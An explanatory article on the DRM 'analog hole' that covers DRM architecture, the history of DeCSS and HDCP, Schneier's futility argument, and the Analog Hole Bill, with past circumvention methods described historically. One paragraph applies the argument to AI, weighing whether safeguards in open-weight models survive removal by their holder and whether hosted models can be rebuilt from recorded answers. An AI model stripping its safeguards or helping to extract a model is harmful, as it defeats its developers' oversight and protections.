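# The analog hole and the argument that content shown to a user cannot be protected from copying

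## What content protection tries to do, and what the analog hole is

Film studios, record companies and streaming services rely on digital rights management (DRM), technology that lets a customer play or use content while restricting copying and other uses. The analog hole is the possibility of recording protected content from the light, sound or signal that a device produces when playing it. A film or a song reaches a person only as light or sound, and cameras and microphones can record both, however well the seller has encrypted the file. DRM cannot control a picture once it has left the screen. Some critics go further and argue that protecting content on the customer's own equipment is futile, and the analog hole is the strongest part of their case.

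### From the server to the eye

A streamed film travels from a server, a computer the provider runs, to a client, the customer's device or program. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems for Secure Mobile Content* (Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, 2023) traces this route for three widely used DRM systems: Google's Widevine, Apple's FairPlay and Microsoft's PlayReady. Most of the description below is of Widevine.

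On the provider's side, a program called a packager cuts the film into short segments, makes each one in several resolutions to suit faster and slower connections, and encrypts them. Encryption uses a number called a key to scramble data so that nobody can unscramble it without the key. FairPlay, for instance, requires a standard cipher with a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, far too many to try. The keys go to a licence server, and the encrypted segments go to a content delivery network, a set of computers that pass them on to customers. Up to this point, the provider or a company working for it controls every machine.

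The segments then cross the internet to the client. The customer can save and share them without harming the provider, because they cannot be played without the key. To get the key, the player application reads which keys the film needs and passes this information to a content decryption module. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026), a draft of the web standard that connects browsers to DRM systems, defines this module as the client component that decrypts the content. The module composes a licence request, and the player relays it to the licence server and passes the licence back to the module. Both messages are encrypted, so the player cannot read them.

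A licence holds one or more keys and sometimes conditions on their use. A key may expire, or work only while the connection to the screen is protected. FairPlay uses expiring keys for rentals. The device will not start a film after its key expires, although a film already playing may finish.

Decryption happens on a device that the customer owns but does not fully control. The customer can even open the chip, but the manufacturer has decided what it will do. At Widevine's highest security level, the device decrypts and handles the video in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor sealed off even from the core of the operating system. At the middle level, the sealed part decrypts the video but then passes it back to the ordinary part of the device. The lowest level uses only software, for devices that have no sealed part. The two higher levels depend on a secret stored in the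 device, which is encrypted with a device-specific key installed at the factory.

The decrypted film is still compressed. A decoder expands it into pixels, the colour values that make up each frame. If the screen is a separate device, the pixels travel to it over a cable, and High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) can encrypt the signal again for that last stretch. The chain of hardware and software that keeps content encrypted or shielded from the device's owner is called the protected path. It ends at the surface of the screen, where the pixels become light. Turning stored data into something a person can see, hear or use is called rendering. In this case it produces light that crosses a room where the customer controls everything, including any camera.

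### The customer as adversary

Encryption was designed to keep outsiders from reading a message, but content protection has to guard against the recipient. Doctorow (2004) explained this mismatch in *Microsoft Research DRM talk* with the stock characters of cryptography. Alice sends Bob a message that Carol wants to read. Carol may intercept the scrambled message and know exactly how the cipher works, but she can't read it as long as Alice and Bob keep the key from her. When Alice sells Bob a film, she is guarding against Bob himself. He must be able to watch it but not copy it. To let him watch it, Alice has to give him the scrambled film, the cipher and the key. Rafi and colleagues likewise say that a DRM system has to count its legitimate users among its potential attackers.

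*DRM talk for HP Research* (2005) uses the example of a shopper who sends a credit-card number to an online store. Encryption protects the number in transit but doesn't control what the store does with it afterwards. DRM is an attempt to control what recipients do with content after they receive it. Encryption's good record in banking or private messaging is therefore poor evidence about DRM, even where the cipher is identical, because the key ends up in a different place.

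The studios replied that they trust the playing equipment, not the person using it. Chris Cookson, then chief technology officer of Warner Bros., described the arrangement to a United States Senate committee in *Testimony of Chris Cookson* (Cookson, 2006). The content is scrambled, anyone who wants to unscramble it must accept a licence to get the keys, and under the licence, the playing equipment must follow the terms of use. A customer might buy one viewing, a week's rental or a permanent copy, each at its own price, and the equipment would enforce the differences between them. On this account, Alice sends the film to a machine built on her terms, and Bob receives only what the machine outputs.

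That design is coherent, but it leaves two separate problems. The first is that the machine has to keep its secrets while sitting in Bob's house. The second, called the analog hole, is that the machine has to output something Bob can see or hear, or his purchase is useless to him.

### What counts as the analog hole

The name refers to analog signals, which reproduce the waveform of a sound or picture directly, for example as a varying voltage, whereas digital signals represent information as ones and zeros. Godwin notes in *What Every Citizen Should Know About DRM*, a primer for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, that modern encryption depends on the digital form. The analog sockets on older televisions followed standards that were more than 50 years old by 2006, and the sets could not decrypt anything, so a player had to send them the picture unscrambled, or "in the clear". Nothing about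 the connection distinguished a television from a recorder.

The equipment for turning the signal back into digital form is equally common. An analog-to-digital converter measures the strength of a signal at regular intervals and stores each measurement as a number. McCullagh (2002), in *Hollywood wants to plug "analog hole," regulate A-D converters*, circulated a notice from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, listing scanners, camcorders, mobile phones, thermometers and seismographs as devices that contain one. A film that has passed through such a converter is a file without DRM. It may have lost some quality in the process, but later digital copies are exact and lose no more. Cookson pointed out that unauthorised copies in the analog era, by contrast, degraded badly.

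Definitions of the analog hole vary in breadth. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade body, defined it narrowly in its *Content Protection Status Report III* (2002), as a "gap in content protection architecture" that opens when protected digital content becomes analog, loses its protection, and then becomes digital again. Godwin's broader definition covers any capture of content as it plays or just before, whether the copier points a camera at the screen, puts a recorder in place of the television, or uses an analog connector.

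Whether the analog hole can close depends on how it is defined. Cookson told the senators that the problem came from the old analog televisions people still owned. If so, it would shrink as they replaced them. Pluralistic (2022), Doctorow's newsletter, instead attributes the hole to human perception. Eyes and ears take in only analog signals, so every film must be converted to analog, and a camcorder fixed in front of a good screen can record it even when there is no analog socket. Both methods work, but manufacturers can remove only the socket, because a screen has to emit light. The broader definition is more useful because it includes the method that no redesign can prevent.

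Two other ways of copying a film often go by the same name, but they work differently. One is to extract a key. Rafi and colleagues report that in 2019 a researcher named Buchanan recovered keys for content under Widevine's software-only level through differential fault analysis, which causes errors in a computation and uses the faulty results to work out the key. Anyone who has the key can decrypt the file that the provider sent. The other way is to copy the decrypted file inside the device, without extracting the key. In 2013, Wang and colleagues built a tool that followed a film through the computer's memory during playback, found where it came out of decryption, copied it there and assembled a new file without DRM. The tool worked against Amazon Instant Video, Hulu, Netflix and Spotify.

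Both methods need a protection to fail, and both copy the film before rendering, so the copier gets the provider's own data rather than a recording of the picture. Engineers can respond by hiding the key better or by moving decryption into a sealed part of the processor, where other programs cannot watch the memory. Someone who films a screen exploits no such fault, so engineers have nothing similar to fix.

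Cookson's testimony made the same distinction from the industry's side. It described circumvention as deliberately using an illegal tool to defeat a lock, whereas the analog hole needs only lawful equipment connected in the normal way, so a customer may not realise that the copying is unauthorised. One borderline case is attaching a recorder to a cable that carries an HDCP-encrypted signal. The copier takes the output, as with the analog hole, but must first defeat the HDCP lock to get anything usable.

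### Where the name came from

People commonly recorded from television and radio long before anyone called this a hole. The word made sense only once content was protected, which happened in the late 1990s, when studios began selling films on encrypted DVDs. By spring 2002 the phrase was in official use. An MPAA report to the Senate Judiciary Committee that April had a section headed "Plugging the Analog Hole", and the EFF notice that McCullagh circulated in May attacked it. MPAA's definition was still changing. Its *Content Protection Status Report II* (2002), from June, says that the term describes a "conversion" of content from digital to analog and back. By November, MPAA was describing the hole as a "gap" caused by that conversion.

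The industry soon tried to drop the phrase. Film, broadcasting and technology companies formed a joint group to work on the problem, the Analog Reconversion Discussion Group. They agreed to say "reconversion" because, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Groups unite to plug analog \`reconversion'*, they were tired of the snickering that "plug the analog hole" provoked. In *the futility of DRM*, an April message to a cryptography mailing list, Schoen (2003) gave "analog reconversion problem" as the current name and "analog hole" as the former one. The new name did not last, and the Senate hearing at which Cookson testified three years later had "The Analog Hole" in its title.

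The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten raised a more serious objection in January 2006, a month after two members of Congress introduced a bill to close the hole. He argued in Princeton CITP's *The Professional Device Hole* that the ease of moving sound and pictures between analog and digital form is "just a fact about the universe". Calling it a hole suggests that someone could fix it. The objection is right about light and sound, and about converters, which are cheap and widely available. It is weaker against the narrow definition, because the sockets on a particular player depend on how that player is designed.

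Critics had complained, in court and before the US Copyright Office, that DRM stopped people from making copies the law allows, such as an excerpt for a review. According to *General Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Schoen, 2003), entertainment companies answered that the analog hole was a safety valve, because anyone with a lawful reason to copy could still record the output. Schoen argued that the companies could not keep offering that assurance while asking for the analog hole to be closed.

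### Open-weight and hosted AI models

AI models also differ in what the customer holds and what the provider keeps. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then run and alter the model, so any safeguard inside it runs on equipment that the developer does not control. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers and sends users only its answers, which they can record as easily as a film. Whether the argument about films applies to open-weight models depends on whether a safeguard can keep working when the person who holds the model wants to remove it. For hosted models, it depends partly on whether someone can rebuild the model from enough recorded answers, and partly on whether a provider can prevent harmful use of an answer that legitimate users also need.

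## The argument that protection on the customer's device must fail

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made a compact case against DRM in "The Futility of Digital Copy Prevention", an essay in the May 15, 2001 issue of his monthly newsletter, *CRYPTO-GRAM*. At the time, the entertainment industry was fighting song-sharing services such as Napster. Schneier based his argument on three facts about digital technology, which he called natural laws.

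### Schneier's three laws

The first law is that anyone can copy a digital file as often as they like, whereas a counterfeiter of Rolex watches has to build each watch.

The second law is that an expert can write software that lets everyone else do what the expert can do. Schneier divided internet users into average users, hackers and professional pirates. Any protection works against average users, because they can do only what their software allows. Hackers are harder to stop, and Schneier took fifteen years of software copy protection as evidence that hackers with enough motivation will defeat any scheme, even one built into hardware. Professional pirates will pay for equipment and even build factories if they expect a profit. He wrote that the industry knew all this and aimed its schemes at average users and most hackers.

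Copy protection that stops only average users is not enough, because a hacker who breaks the scheme can write the method into a program and put it online. Average users who could never have found the method can then run the program, and the scheme no longer stops anyone. By contrast, a safe that defeats 99.9% of burglars is a good one, because a burglar from the other 0.1% will probably never try to open it.

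Schneier's third law is that the internet has no political borders. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 United States law, banned programs that break copy protection, but it did not bind people elsewhere. Other countries could pass similar laws, but Schneier did not expect such laws to ever cover the whole world. People could therefore keep downloading the programs from countries that had not banned them.

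Schneier also considered moving decryption from the computer into the monitor and speakers. Customers can run their own software on a computer but not on a sealed device such as a CD player, so he accepted that this would make the protection harder to break, but he denied that it would make breaking it impossible. He concluded that trying to make digital files uncopyable was like trying to make water "not wet", and that sellers should instead find income that does not depend on scarcity, as the Grateful Dead did by letting fans tape concerts and charging for the performances. Fifteen years later, *Security quotes of the week* (2016), a column on the news site LWN, quoted Doctorow using the same water comparison.

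### Wallach's and Doctorow's versions

Five months after Schneier's essay, the computer scientist Dan Wallach argued mainly from history in *Copy Protection Technology Is Doomed* (2001). Some of the schemes he listed did not depend on a hidden key. Digital audio tape recorders, for example, read a label stored with the music that indicated whether copying was allowed. This worked only as long as every manufacturer built recorders that followed the label. Users could get around the restriction once a single model ignored the label or someone altered the software in an existing one.

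Sony's PlayStation shows the same weakness in a device from a single manufacturer. Sony put deliberate errors on its game discs that ordinary CD burners would not reproduce, and the console refused any disc without them. Hobbyists soldered in a cheap chip that supplied the expected errors whatever disc was in the drive. Wallach's examples therefore widen the argument, because a customer who controls a device may be able to extract its secrets, but may also be able to change what it does, which makes extracting them unnecessary.

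In a 2004 talk at Microsoft, Doctorow argued that DRM systems fail because the buyer is also the attacker, so the seller has to hand the attacker the key. He said the cause was not stupid designers, brilliant attackers or faulty algorithms. He added that breaking these systems takes minutes or days, and only rarely months. His structural argument does not support that timetable, since a key in the attacker's possession can still be hard to extract.

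### The four premises

Put together, these versions make an argument with four premises:

1. The device must hold what it needs to decrypt the content.
2. The output must leave the protected path, because otherwise nobody could see or hear it.
3. Among many users, at least one will capture the content, either inside the device or at its output.
4. One captured copy can reach everyone.

If all four hold, anyone who wants an unprotected copy of a widely sold work will eventually be able to get one, even if very few people can make one.

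Premises 1 and 2 describe separate opportunities to copy, and the argument needs only one of them. Preventing copying would therefore require both a chip whose key cannot be extracted and a screen that no camera can record. Premises 3 and 4 depend less on the device than on the number of customers and the speed of their networks. Schneier's second law is another version of premise 4, in which people share a program for copying films and not just one copied film.

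The argument does not establish when protection will fail. It holds whether a film leaks on the day of release or three years later, a difference that matters a great deal to the studio. It also does not show that most customers will look for the unprotected copy or that sales will fall.

Premise 1 is almost true by definition for a film that plays on the customer's own equipment. The dispute is over whether the owner can get the key out of a device that holds it. The DVD was the first big public test of this question.

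### What a DVD player had to contain

The studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996 and began selling encrypted DVDs early the next year. Player manufacturers had to take a licence with strict security terms, which, among other things, forbade them to supply a digital output that a customer could use for copying. This history is in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (Kaplan, 2000), a US federal judge's ruling against a magazine that had posted a program for decrypting the discs.

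CSS used three layers of keys, according to the Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003). Every manufacturer received at least one of about 400 play keys and built it into its players. The disc carried many copies of the disk key, each encrypted with one of the play keys. The player used its play key to decrypt the disk key, the disk key to decrypt the title key, and the title key to decrypt the film.

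A DVD player did not contact the studio before playing a disc, so everything it needed had to be on the disc or in the player. The customer had both, and premise 1 therefore held exactly. A player also held more than it needed for any one film, because its play key worked on every disc. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, Schneier (1999) called this a global secret, because anyone who extracted one key from one player could decrypt every DVD.

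Because there were 400 play keys, the licensing body could respond if someone extracted one. It could leave the matching copy of the disk key off new discs, and players relying on that play key would not be able to open them. Discs already sold would be unaffected.

### Why the attackers did not need to defeat the cipher

Norwegian prosecutors charged a teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, over DeCSS, a program that saved a decrypted copy of a DVD to a computer's hard disk. Both courts that heard the case acquitted him. In *The Norwegian DVD case*, the appeal judges (Skjæggestad, Stavang and colleagues, 2003) set out the order in which people had got past CSS, and that order matters for premise 1.

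In April 1999, someone known as Landy captured film data from a software player while it was showing a film. The player had already decrypted the data, so Landy needed neither a key nor knowledge of the cipher. By September, someone known as "the nomad" had studied another software player, made by Xing, and worked out the secret decryption algorithm. Xing had left its play keys almost unprotected. Johansen combined the nomad's code with another programmer's code for authentication between the drive and the player. He added a simple interface and released DeCSS on 6 October. The program decrypted discs the same way a licensed player did, using a licensed player's key.

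Frank Stevenson, later a witness in the case, did not show how weak the cipher was until after that. CSS keys were 40 bits long because US export law at the time did not allow longer ones. That allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys, but Stevenson found that the design gave only 16 bits of real protection, or 65,536 keys. His program could decrypt a disc in less than a second without any play key.

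A better cipher would have prevented Stevenson's attack but not Landy's or the nomad's, which is why Schneier wrote in 1999 that the scheme would have been flawed even with triple-DES, a far stronger cipher. The software player had to decrypt the film on the customer's computer, so anyone who knew where to look could find both the film and the key there.

The attackers worried only briefly about the licensing body's power to withdraw keys. Johansen posted the source code of DeCSS by mistake on 6 October and removed it the same day because it contained the Xing key, which he did not want the licensing body to withdraw. A programmer named Brian Demsky had already downloaded a copy. The Oslo first instance court found that three days later Demsky had identified about 400 play keys. Withdrawing them all would have made new discs unplayable in every player already sold.

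The failure of CSS is strong evidence about software players on ordinary computers but weak evidence about anything else, because the attackers never had to open a chip. Stig Frode Mjølsnes and Håkon Styri, experts who reported to the Norwegian prosecutors, distinguished between keeping a player's keys from being read and keeping anyone from tapping the decrypted film. They thought tamperproof hardware could do both, while a software-only player could hardly do either. Schneier accepted that CSS would work "if you assume secure hardware", but dismissed tamperproof hardware as largely a myth. He may be right, but that was a judgement about engineering that the DVD case did not test.

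Satellite broadcasters gave each pay-television subscriber a smartcard, a plastic card with a chip that held the keys. The copy protection chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* describes what followed (Anderson 2020, *Copyright and DRM*). In the mid-1990s, pirates were selling clones of each new card within months of its release. By mid-1995, pirate cards were costing the British broadcaster Sky 5% of its revenue. Card makers then built secret algorithms into the circuitry, so an attacker had to trace thousands of logic gates, which only a handful of laboratories could do. The industry hired many of those laboratories as consultants, watched the others, and took the main commercial pirates to court. The keys were still in subscribers' homes, but extracting them had become so expensive that few people could do it, and lawyers and private detectives could deal with those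 few.

Some sellers can avoid premise 1. Anderson notes that a software company can keep a critical part of its program on a server, so the customer never has a complete copy to attack. A studio cannot hold back part of a film, because the customer has paid to see all of it.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

Critics of DRM often say that protecting content on a customer's device is impossible. They use "impossible" to make three claims, which are supported in very different ways.

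One claim in this argument is that nobody can prevent people from copying bits. It appears in Schneier's first law and the comparison with water, and Wallach treats the ease of copying as almost as basic as the speed of light. The claim is true, but it does little to undermine DRM, which lets people copy encrypted files and is meant to make the copies useless without a key. Copying becomes a problem for DRM when the key is easy to find. Skjæggestad and colleagues describe how pirates with special equipment could duplicate a whole DVD with its encryption intact. The pirates did not have to decrypt anything, since every licensed player already had a key that opened the disc. Streaming services avoid this problem by sending the keys separately from the film.

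A bolder claim is that a key cannot stay hidden from someone who owns the device containing it. A post on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, compared anyone selling unbreakable DRM to the charlatans who promote perpetual-motion machines. The comparison is too strong, because a perpetual-motion machine would violate the conservation of energy, whereas a chip that kept its key hidden for twenty years would only be an exception to a long run of precedents. Those precedents include CSS, the early pay-TV cards and, in 2019, the software-only level of Widevine. They show only what attackers have managed so far, and the difficulty varies enormously from one device to another. Theorems limit how well programs can hide secrets in general, but they do not show that every player's key can be extracted.

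The remaining claim, premise 2, is that nobody can prevent the recording of something people can see or hear. This claim does come from physics. Yet Schneier's 2001 essay never mentions cameras or microphones. When he rejected the plan to move decryption into the monitor, he argued that hackers would eventually break into it. He could have added that a camera can record the screen without anyone breaking into the monitor.

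"Impossible" is also ambiguous about who can copy. The four premises show that a studio cannot stop every customer from copying a film. They do not show that it cannot stop any customer, a much stronger claim that Schneier himself denied when he wrote that any measure works against average users. His prediction that "everyone will have access" requires only that one person break the protection and the rest find the result, as premises 3 and 4 describe. Customers can therefore still get a copy even if a scheme stops 99.9% of them from making one.

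### Delay and deterrence

The best reply from DRM's defenders is that protection doesn't have to last for ever or stop everyone. It is worth buying if it delays copying until a film has earned most of its money, or if it makes copying too much trouble for most customers.

The cryptographer Paul Kocher took roughly this position in 2003, when his firm was developing a copy-protection scheme. The firm's technical report, Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003), *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, lists "risk management" and "renewability", the ability to repair a system after a break, among its keywords. In Fisher (2003), *Cryptography Guru Paul Kocher Speaks Out*, an interview for the trade magazine eWeek, Kocher said he expected attackers to break a player's security and studios to respond by stopping future films from playing on it. "We're building a stalemate", he said. Markowitz (2003), in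 a reply on a cryptography mailing list, quoted a message that called the remark absurd coming from such a savvy expert.

Wallach had already explained the problems with withdrawing keys. When a studio shuts out a player that someone has broken, it also shuts out innocent customers who bought the same model, and the seller has to replace their machines. Attackers can take a key from a different model, and the old key still opens films released before the withdrawal. These problems are serious, but they do not make Kocher's position absurd. He had conceded that attackers would break the protection each time, and was arguing that a studio could still make money between breaks.

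Pay television gives that position some support. From the late 1980s, some broadcasters scrambled each line of the picture by cutting it at a secret point and swapping the two halves. Neighbouring lines look much alike, so a computer can work out where the cuts fell without knowing any key. Markus Kuhn did this in 1995, but needed a university supercomputer to keep up with a live broadcast. By 2000 an ordinary PC could manage it, and in the next few years the main broadcasters in rich countries switched to digital encryption. Anderson judged that the old scrambling lasted "(just) long enough". It was fatally flawed from the beginning, but for about a decade hardly anyone had the computing power to exploit the flaw.

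Deterrence is harder to assess. Schneier partly accepted the argument for it in another essay, *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, where he wrote that restricting what people can do on their own computers "keeps the honest honest" and is sometimes good enough. Doctorow disagreed, telling Microsoft that keeping an honest user honest is like keeping a tall user tall. He described a mother of three who bought *Toy Story* on DVD and tried to copy it to videotape so that her children would wear out the tape instead of the disc. The copy failed because of Macrovision, a system that disrupts the signal going to a video recorder. A $10 gadget would have defeated it, but she didn't know that. Doctorow expected her to download the next film from a file-sharing network.

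The story is only an anecdote. The deterrent worked on her that day, but she was a paying customer with a harmless purpose, and anyone who knew about the gadget could ignore it. Doctorow's other, more damaging objection is that an ordinary user does not have to break any protection, because a search engine will find a copy that someone else has already decrypted. How much this matters depends on how hard it is to find and download the copy. Skjæggestad and colleagues estimated that in 1999 an uncompressed film would have taken about 12 days to transfer over an ISDN line, a common home connection at the time, so buying the disc was easier.

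DVD sales kept growing after DeCSS appeared, as Godwin points out, and by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from them. This growth is evidence against the prediction that breaking the scheme would destroy the market. But it is poor evidence for DRM, because programs that defeated CSS were already free to download. Slow internet connections and the convenience of discs may each have protected the studios better than CSS did.

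The defenders' reply does not refute the conclusion of the four premises. Kocher did not deny that attackers would succeed, and a delay is temporary. But the reply does challenge the word "futility" in Schneier's title. Schneier described the industry as wanting only to make copying "hard enough to save their existing business". His argument that every scheme can be broken and that the breaks will spread shows only that copying cannot stay hard for ever. Whether it can stay hard for long enough depends on how soon someone captures a particular film and how easily other people can find the copy.

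Wallach thought the only lasting answer to free copies was a reasonably priced service that was "irresistibly better". The music and film industries have since moved to something like that through subscription services such as Spotify and Netflix, though Netflix still encrypts its films.

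## Recording at the output, and attempts to prevent it

Under premise 2, a film or song must leave the protected path before anyone can watch or hear it. Film and music companies cannot change that, so they have tried to disrupt recorders, have them built to block copying, or move the end of the protected path closer to the customer's eyes and ears. These efforts began with videotape in the 1970s, and each blocked only some ways of recording.

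### Macrovision

Televisions and video recorders react differently to the same analog signal, and in the 1980s the company Macrovision exploited this difference. Its system replaced Copyguard, a 1975 system that made the picture unstable on some televisions even when people played tapes they had bought.

An analog television signal describes the picture line by line. The signal also includes several lines between pictures that never reach the screen, known as the vertical blanking interval. Macrovision added pulses of excessive voltage to these lines. The pulses did not affect most televisions, although they made the picture roll on some. A video recorder, however, has an automatic gain control, a circuit that measures the strength of the incoming signal and adjusts the amplification so that weak and strong signals record at about the same level. The pulses made this circuit change the amplification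 repeatedly, so the copy swung between dark and bright.

A recorder without that circuit made a good copy. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act banned companies from making or importing such recorders after April 2002. The pulses had originally worked by interfering with the recording, but manufacturers now built DVD recorders to detect them, display a message that the source was copy-protected, and stop. Many DVD recorders also misidentified the unsteady signal of a worn tape as Macrovision and would not copy their owners' home movies.

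Macrovision had to put the pulses in lines of the video signal that viewers would not see, so a filter could blank those lines without harming the picture. Hobbyists could build these filters from a cheap microcontroller and a few other parts, and shops sold them as "video stabilisers", like the $10 gadget in Doctorow's story.

### Watermarks and the SDMI challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record companies and technology firms, tried putting a watermark in the music itself. A watermark is a slight change to a sound or picture that people do not notice but a detector can find. A well-designed one survives being played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. It lets a recorder or player recognise marked music and refuse it, but does not itself prevent recording. Control therefore moves from the output to the next device in the chain.

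In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to defeat six candidate technologies, four of them watermarks, within about three weeks. For each watermark it supplied one song both with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark only. Participants had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound. SDMI did not explain how the technologies worked. A team that included Felten compared the two versions of the first song to find out what the mark had changed, and reported defeating all four watermarks.

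*Reading Between the Lines*, a 2001 paper by Scott Craver and colleagues, describes the team's work. Schoen cites it and says some researchers thought SDMI had published too little to be assessed properly. That makes the result worse for SDMI, because a pirate would have had more to work with. Once players with detectors were on sale, anyone could have bought one and tested altered songs on it. SDMI threatened to sue the researchers over their analysis, and according to Felten's post for Princeton CITP, the initiative "went down in flames" in 2002.

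The challenge showed only that four particular watermarks were weak. Schoen reported that dozens of others had been defeated by very simple methods, such as slightly changing the playback speed, and that nobody had found a way to prove a watermark secure. His more general objection, which came from a 1998 paper by Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz, applies however good the watermark is. Someone copying a film can scramble the signal before it reaches the recorder, for instance by swapping light and dark, and then unscramble the stored copy. The scrambling hides the watermark from the detector but leaves the final copy watchable, so designers cannot rely on their assumption that nobody will make a film unwatchable to hide its mark.

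Moving the detector from the recorder to the player avoids that trick, because the player has to receive the film or song in a form people can enjoy. DVD-Audio, a high-quality music disc, used this arrangement. After people learned to copy the decrypted contents of these discs, the news site CDRinfo reported that they still could not remove the watermark. A DVD-Audio player that detected a mark from a different disc would stop after thirty seconds. People could avoid this restriction by playing the copy on something that did not check for the mark, such as ordinary music software on a computer. A watermark meant to block playback works only on equipment that checks for it, unlike a forensic watermark, which is used to trace leaked copies.

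### Encrypted cables

HDCP, which Intel released in 2000, extends the protected path along the cable to the screen. Before sending a film, the player checks that the screen has keys from the licensing body. To get those keys, the screen's manufacturer has to promise, among other things, not to build a device that copies.

The first version used a short calculation to give the player and the screen a shared key. The licensing body kept a secret table M, a grid of 40 by 40 numbers that was symmetric, meaning that the entry in row 3, column 7 equalled the entry in row 7, column 3. Every device A received a public list v<sub>A</sub> of 40 zeros and ones, exactly twenty of them ones, and 40 secret keys calculated as

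u<sub>A</sub> = M v<sub>A</sub>.

When A was connected to another device B, they exchanged their public lists. Each device then added up its own secret keys at the positions where the other's list had a one. A's total was v<sub>B</sub>·(M v<sub>A</sub>), and B's was v<sub>A</sub>·(M v<sub>B</sub>). Because M was symmetric, the totals were equal, and both devices could use the result as a key without sending it over the cable. The keys and totals were 56 bits long, and the devices discarded any overflow.

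This calculation uses only addition, which made it cheap to build into a television but also insecure. Suppose device D's public list equals A's plus B's minus C's. D's secret keys are then the same combination of the other devices' secret keys, so anyone who has extracted the keys of A, B and C can compute D's without access to D. Scott Crosby and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that the keys of about 40 devices would be enough to reconstruct the whole table.

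In September 2010 someone posted the master key online, and Intel confirmed that it worked. The licensing body could still block individual devices, but anyone with the master key could generate a new valid key each time a device was blocked.

HDCP 2 replaced this scheme with standard ciphers. Researchers found a serious flaw in version 2.1 in 2012, and version 2.2 fixed it, but older equipment was harder to fix. In 2015 a Chinese company, LegendSky, began selling a box that converted a signal protected by version 2.2 into one that older screens could accept. Warner Bros. sued, and LegendSky argued that its box converted the protection to an older version rather than removing it. The parties settled in 2016.

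Even a perfect HDCP would protect video only on the cable. Wang, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explained in *Steal This Movie* (2013) that an ordinary computer decrypted a streamed film in memory and then encrypted it again for the cable, which left the film exposed between the two steps. All the streaming services they examined also allowed playback without HDCP, because many customers had machines that lacked it. Newer devices can prevent this exposure in memory by decrypting video in a sealed part of the processor, but encryption cannot stop a camera from recording the screen.

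### The Analog Hole Bill

HDCP could not protect video sent through the analog sockets on equipment people already owned. In December 2005, US Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced the Digital Transition Content Security Act, soon nicknamed the Analog Hole Bill. It would have regulated devices that convert analog video to digital, such as computer capture cards.

Cookson told the Senate in 2006 that the studios wanted a law because manufacturers accepted the studios' terms to get decryption keys, and an analog signal needs no key. Some manufacturers voluntarily checked analog signals for copying restrictions and obeyed them, but they risked losing customers to competitors that did not. Cookson had seen a capture card on sale for about $25 with a $25 rebate.

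The bill would have required digitising devices to look for two signals. One, CGMS-A, was a code in the hidden lines of the picture that set whether a customer could make no copies, one generation of copies or any number. Like Macrovision's pulses, this code was easy to remove, and equipment could also lose it by accident. The other signal, VEIL, was a mark in the visible picture that showed only that the film was under copyright and should carry a CGMS-A code, so a recorder could use it to detect that the code was missing. Cookson said most programmes would allow one generation of copying, so people could still record a show to watch later, but that studios could forbid any copying of DVDs and pay-per-view films.

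He also explained why the studios had not asked Congress to ban analog outputs instead. Under a ban, old televisions would not have worked with new players, which would have hurt the people least able to replace their televisions. Old players would still have had analog outputs, and the ban would not have restricted the converters.

Cookson put the cost at about one cent per device, while opponents spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars. At one cent each, even $100 million would pay for 10 billion devices, so either at least one side was badly wrong or the two were counting different things. Redesign and testing could cost far more than the added component.

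EFF had already attacked the technical approach in Schoen's 2003 comments to the industry's discussion group. Millions of unrestricted digitisers were in use, hobbyists could build more, and customers could import them. The world had more analog-to-digital converter chips than people. CGMS-A's own promoters conceded that a cheap box could strip out the code. Schoen also worried that removing the code might remove captions for deaf viewers, which use the same hidden lines.

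Felten focused on the bill's exemption for professional equipment. A device would lose the exemption if people outside the trade commonly bought it, so a manufacturer might break the law by cutting its prices too far. He also pointed to a rule that the protections must be difficult to defeat even with "professional tools or equipment". In his Princeton CITP post he called this impossible, since the bill left professional tools unregulated. His reading is open to question, because rules of this kind usually concern the tools an engineer would use to open and alter a consumer device, and a manufacturer can make that difficult even if the tools are unregulated. The exemption was still a gap, because anyone who obtained a professional recorder could use it to digitise a film.

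The studios and their critics were partly arguing about different people. Cookson said the technology was meant to show ordinary customers where the line was, not to resist determined pirates, and he believed most customers would not cross it. An engineer at Scientific Atlanta, which made cable boxes that already supported CGMS-A, agreed in Next TV's *Fire In the 'Analog Hole'*, saying it "keeps honest people honest". Dan Glickman, the head of the MPAA, went further. According to *That Analog Hole—Again?* in Stereophile, a magazine for audio enthusiasts, he told the Senate that an honest consumer would "have no reason to know that the analog hole has been closed". The magazine replied that such restrictions mostly obstruct honest customers, who expect to record what they have paid for and play it on equipment they already own.

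It was also unclear how much piracy went through analog outputs. Bob Zitter, HBO's technology chief, told Next TV that every pirated scene of *The Sopranos* online had come from an analog output. Joe Born, who ran the recorder company Neuros, said that pirates were already using much better methods, which the law already banned. Both had money at stake, and they may have had different material in mind. The analog output was an obvious source for a new television episode with no disc on sale, but DeCSS gave a better copy of a film on DVD.

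The bill would also have blocked the workaround that entertainment companies had cited in defence of DRM. A teacher who needed a short excerpt from a disc marked "copy never" could still record it through the analog socket. Schoen had asked what the teacher was supposed to do if the recorder would not copy it. Two advocacy groups had tried to ask the companies proposing the technology about lawful uses, but the discussion group removed their questions from its questionnaire. Cookson's allowance for recording television did not help the teacher, because it did not cover discs that studios had marked against copying.

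The bill went to a House subcommittee and never came to a vote. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2007.

### Sound on its way to the loudspeaker

A modern device can keep video sealed or encrypted from the processor to the screen, whereas a personal computer cannot protect sound in the same way. The sealed part of the processor can decrypt a soundtrack, but ordinary sound hardware cannot decrypt anything, so the audio must reach it unencrypted.

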